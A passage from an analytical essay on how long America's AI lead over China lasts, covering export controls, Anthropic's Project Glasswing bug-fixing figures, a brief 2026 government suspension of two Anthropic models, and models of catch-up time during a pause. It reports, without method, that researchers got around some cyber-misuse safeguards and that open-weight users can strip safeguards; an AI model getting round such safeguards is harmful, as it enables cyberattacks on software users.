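The test also needs several releases before and after the change in policy. The seven matches dated to within half a month or so in the earlier table, from o1-preview onwards, took 5.7 months on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 months. If future matches vary as much, three before and three after would give a difference with this standard error:

1.6 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 1.3 months

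That is enough to detect a delay of four months, but not a delay of one or two. Even this may be optimistic, because the seven figures come from different testers and some of the figures are for the same model. For the limits on renting, three affected releases would take until about November 2028 if they came six months apart.

Finally, the test needs a comparison case to show what would have happened without the controls. Google, xAI and Meta are imperfect candidates. All three could buy American chips freely, yet at the end of July 2026 their best models were more than seven months behind on Epoch's index, a longer lag than the estimate for K3. A company can therefore fall behind for reasons other than a lack of access to chips.

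It would be better to compare Chinese companies that rent many chips abroad with those that rely on chips at home, before and after February 2027. If only the first group slows down, the new rule is a likely cause. The two groups should be chosen so that they distilled American models to a similar extent, because American companies strengthened their safeguards at about the same time.

They should also have similar amounts of money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage of computing power at Chinese labs, especially start-ups, to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. If Moonshot slowed down and Alibaba didn't, a lack of money could be the reason. If both slowed down after losing rented chips, the case against the controls would be much weaker.

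Matching times would still cover only part of what the controls are meant to do. *How US Export Controls Have and Haven't Curbed Chinese AI* (Miller, 2025) proposes judging them by China's ability to make chips, the sophistication of its models and its share of the market for AI infrastructure. Controls could succeed on one measure and fail on another, for example by delaying Chinese models by four months while helping Huawei win customers it would otherwise have lost to Nvidia.

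## What can be done with a lead of a few months?

In 2026 Anthropic used its lead to help defenders repair software before attackers had an equally capable model. The US government then tried to prevent foreign access to two later Anthropic models. In September, Dario Amodei argued that America's lead over China also determines how much democracies can safely slow AI development.

### Time to prepare

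AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models, which it measured at four to seven months in cybersecurity, as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed model can look for weaknesses in their own systems before anyone can run an equally good model without safeguards. The deadline is firm because a developer can't take back an open-weight release. Users can strip out the safeguards and run private copies that nobody monitors, whereas the developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them or withdraw the model.

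Anthropic tried to use this time through Project Glasswing, which from 7 April 2026 gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced the addition of about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, so between December 2026 and June 2027. Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang said in June 2026 that China would have one before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

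### What Project Glasswing fixed

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 weaknesses of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. But outsiders can't count most of the partners' repairs. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly repair their own products, and those repairs don't appear in Anthropic's public records (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026).

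We know more about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. The model first lists possible security problems. An outside security firm usually tries to reproduce each one and judges its severity, and Anthropic reports the real ones to the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers then have to write a fix, and users have to install it.

By 22 May, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate bugs, but outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 of them. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports and published 97 fixes, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write fixes.

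By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of 629 fixes. The security company VulnCheck found far fewer. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 37,966 candidates. The success rate depends on which figures we divide:

| Fixes | Out of | Share fixed |
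|---|---|---|
| 217 in the public ledger | 37,966 candidates | 0.6% |
| 629 known to Anthropic | 37,966 candidates | 1.7% |
| 629 known to Anthropic | 5,087 reported vulnerabilities | 12.4% |

The first two shares are poor measures of the repair work. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it, so many candidates may need no fix. The third share is a better measure of what maintainers have done, but it leaves out real vulnerabilities among the candidates still waiting for review.

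Anthropic's records are also inconsistent. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck found in September that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes but its ledger showed only 202. Over the next two months the dashboard gained 208 fixes and the ledger 15, so the ledger is probably incomplete. In June, the security expert Schneier (2026) had already complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check. Anthropic argues that publishing details before users have installed a fix would help attackers.

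The weaknesses were also less serious than the model rated them. Garrity compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there. The outside firms confirmed that about 91% of the candidates they reviewed were real, but Anthropic probably sent them the most promising ones first. Maintainers of curl, the heavily audited program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic tool that leaves more of the checking to maintainers.

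Maintainers fixed 208 reported vulnerabilities in about 60 days in September and October. At that pace, they would need more than three years to fix the 4,458 that were still open. This estimate is rough because some reports will turn out to be wrong and Anthropic misses fixes that maintainers don't announce. But the list of candidate vulnerabilities grew by almost 12,000 in the same two months.

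The main constraint is therefore people's time, and a better model does little to ease it. Businesses using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model available to any customer, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. In a July survey of more than 80 senior security managers in the United States, 37% said their biggest obstacle to securing the software they rely on was finding more weaknesses than they could repair. Only 11% planned to make more scanning their next investment. Extra months of exclusive access to a model help defenders only if they can also repair what it finds.

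### How far GPT-5.5 shortened the window

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the defenders' lead had ended that day, Glasswing would have protected very little. Maintainers took an average of two weeks to fix a serious bug, and that average covers only the bugs they had fixed by May. Convention then allows users about 45 days to install the update before anyone publishes the details, so even a quick repair takes about two months from report to installation.

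But GPT-5.5 was a closed model, and AISI's window closes only when attackers can get the capability without the same safeguards. GPT-5.5 was also weaker than Mythos Preview at developing exploits. Its release ended Anthropic's near-monopoly on this level of cyber capability and gave defenders outside Glasswing another strong model. The release may also have shortened the window somewhat, because safeguards can fail. A month later, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview.

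The window more plausibly ended in late August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. By Z.ai's own figures, that model nearly matched Mythos Preview's April level at developing exploits. If so, the window lasted almost five months, and Anthropic had to report a weakness by about the start of July for users to have the fix in time. Independent results were less favourable to GLM-5.3, and if they are right, defenders had longer.

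By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. That low number is reassuring, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the repairs prevented, since attackers might never have found most of these vulnerabilities.

### Eighteen days of model controls

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both from foreign nationals.

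Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the restrictions in a letter to Amodei. Its central demand, quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, was that Anthropic apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting the models to any country or giving any foreign person access, wherever that person was. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. Its authority came from the Export Administration Regulations, which also govern chip exports, according to Dasgupta (2026) in *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

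The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because the regulations treat giving them access to controlled technology as a "deemed export". Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

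Lutnick didn't explain in his letter why the controls were necessary. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against cyber misuse. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) reports that this made the White House worry about China's access to the model.

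In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt all new frontier releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic later found in tests that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Moonshot is Chinese, so a foreign developer already had the ability that the order was apparently meant to keep from foreigners.

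Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result. The government may also have feared a more serious failure later. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so anyone who got around all of Fable 5's safeguards would have had capabilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic had acknowledged that it probably couldn't make the safeguards perfect. These concerns are reasonable grounds for a brief pause while experts check the evidence, but weaker grounds for an open-ended order that gave no reasons.

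The episode led to some changes. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company promised government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a safeguard failure is. One criterion is how much more the failure lets a user do than other available tools would, which was the main point in dispute in June. Anthropic could have done all this without a suspension, though perhaps not as quickly.

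The clearest effect on a rival was in the United States, where OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol more widely on 9 July, so the request probably didn't delay the company much. The order also shortened the defenders' window, because American Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks and foreign partners lost it for longer.

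The suspension may have slowed Moonshot slightly. If the company trained Kimi K3 partly on Fable 5's answers, as American agencies claim, it had at most 18 days to collect them before K3 came out, about half the time it would otherwise have had. K3 might have been better without the suspension, but Moonshot still released it in July. Controls on a model can keep rivals from using it or copying its answers, but rivals can still develop the same capability themselves.

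China may adopt similar controls. ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report of 7 July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Foreign companies that had switched to Chinese models to escape American restrictions could then lose access to those too.

### Slowing down without falling behind

In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei argued that America's lead over China limits how far democracies can "pace" AI development, or deliberately slow it, for example so that safety research can keep up. If they slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will overtake them. He concluded that democracies should keep the lead as large as possible, to give themselves "breathing room".

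In her reply, Qian asked how large a lead would be enough. She had put the question to people in Washington who wanted tighter controls on chips and distillation so that America could slow down, and none had a clear answer. She inferred from the proposed policies that the answer was "the larger, the better".

Without a target for how long the lead should be, people can call any lead too short. Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. One way to get further ahead is to speed up American AI research, including by letting AI models do more of it. That could bring forward the dangers that make people want to slow down.

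She also thinks people underestimate how secure the lead is because they count Chinese advantages that matter little over the length of a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into AI computing. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

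Amodei's claim that a longer lead allows a longer slowdown can be right without exact figures. But a government that wants to act on it would need to know how much time safety work requires and how long the follower would take to catch up, and neither Amodei nor Qian gives those figures.

### Why catching up can take longer than the lag

Gan offers a way to estimate catch-up time, the time a follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. In his model, the follower makes progress in two ways:

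follower's progress per month = own research + diffusion rate × capability gap

Diffusion slows down as the gap closes, because the follower has less left to learn from the leader. Own research continues regardless. If the speed of own research stays constant, the catch-up time is:

catch-up time = ln(1 + diffusion ÷ own research) ÷ diffusion rate

Both speeds in the brackets are those on the day the leader stops.

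Suppose the leader is six points ahead and gains one point a month. The follower also gains one point a month, 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research, so it stays six months behind. Its diffusion rate is about 13% of the gap each month. Now suppose the leader stops gaining points.

| Months after the leader stops | Capability gap | Follower's monthly gain | Gain from diffusion | Calendar lag |
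|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 6.0 months |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 6.5 months |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 7.9 months |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 9.7 months |
| 12 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The follower needs 12 months to close a six-month lead because it has less and less to copy. If all its progress came from its own research, it would need only six months.

The last column shows why calendar lag is misleading during a pause. Six months into the pause, the follower reaches a level that the leader passed 7.9 months earlier, 1.9 months before stopping. The calendar lag therefore keeps rising until the follower catches up, even though the gap in capability is shrinking.

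### How far to trust the 12 months

Gan assumes a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, both taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than derived from data. He then works out how much diffusion would make those two numbers consistent. The result is 80% of the follower's initial progress in the simple version above and 81% in his full model, where research speeds up over time. If the lead were eight months and the catch-up time still 12, the simple version would need only 58%.

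There is no good measurement of how much of a follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, although the catch-up time depends heavily on it. In Gan's full model, a follower six months behind would need 9.1 months to catch up if diffusion supplied 61% of its initial progress, and 7.6 months if it supplied 41%. With no diffusion and as much computing power as the leader, it would need 4.4 months.

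The model also starts when an AI system can automate the engineering work of machine learning, a point that AI hasn't necessarily reached. From then on, better AI systems speed up research on both sides, and computing power doubles every six months. The results are therefore a scenario for a later stage of AI development, and we can't apply them directly to the gap between the best American and Chinese models of 2026.

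### Slowing down instead of stopping

The same equation suggests that a leader can slow down for much longer than Amodei's argument implies and stay ahead, as long as it still progresses faster than the follower could through its own research alone, which in the example is 0.2 points a month. If the leader halved its speed, the gap would shrink from six points to a little over two and then stay there. After two years the leader would have made 12 months less progress than at its old speed, which is twice its original lead, but it would still be ahead.

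The leader would have less room for error, though. With a gap of about two points, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to under seven. It also couldn't repeat this calculation with confidence in the real world, because it would have to know how fast the follower could move on its own.

The lead is hard to lengthen in the model. Halving the diffusion rate, which Gan associates with better protection of research secrets, raises the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as a stand-in for limits on chips, raises it to 13.5 months. If these figures are roughly right, tighter controls could add a few months for safety work, but not years.

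### A lead as insurance for an agreement

If both countries agreed to pause, the leader's lead would give it time to respond to cheating. Gan finds that this time would shrink during the pause even if neither side improved its models, because both would keep adding chips. A follower that secretly resumed work on the first day of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. If it resumed after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months.

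The shorter the response time, the more monitoring each country needs to deter the other from cheating. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. That figure depends on values he chose for illustration. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts almost 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, the countries never sign.

The effect of a pause depends even more on what happens afterwards. Gan assumes that two countries racing at full speed would face an 80% chance of an AI catastrophe. A two-year joint pause with continued safety research cuts this to 7% if the danger ends when the first country finishes developing AI that surpasses human experts. If the other country's development stays dangerous until it finishes too, the chance is still 79%. The 7% figure holds only if the leader uses its finished AI to make the follower's harmless,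 which is a much stronger assumption than a lead of a few months.

A national lead is also hard to use when several companies share it. OpenAI and Anthropic are often only weeks apart, so either could fall behind the other long before China caught up. Gan (2026) models this competition in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, when one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, so the risk falls much less than it would under a rule that binds them all. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September, commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.
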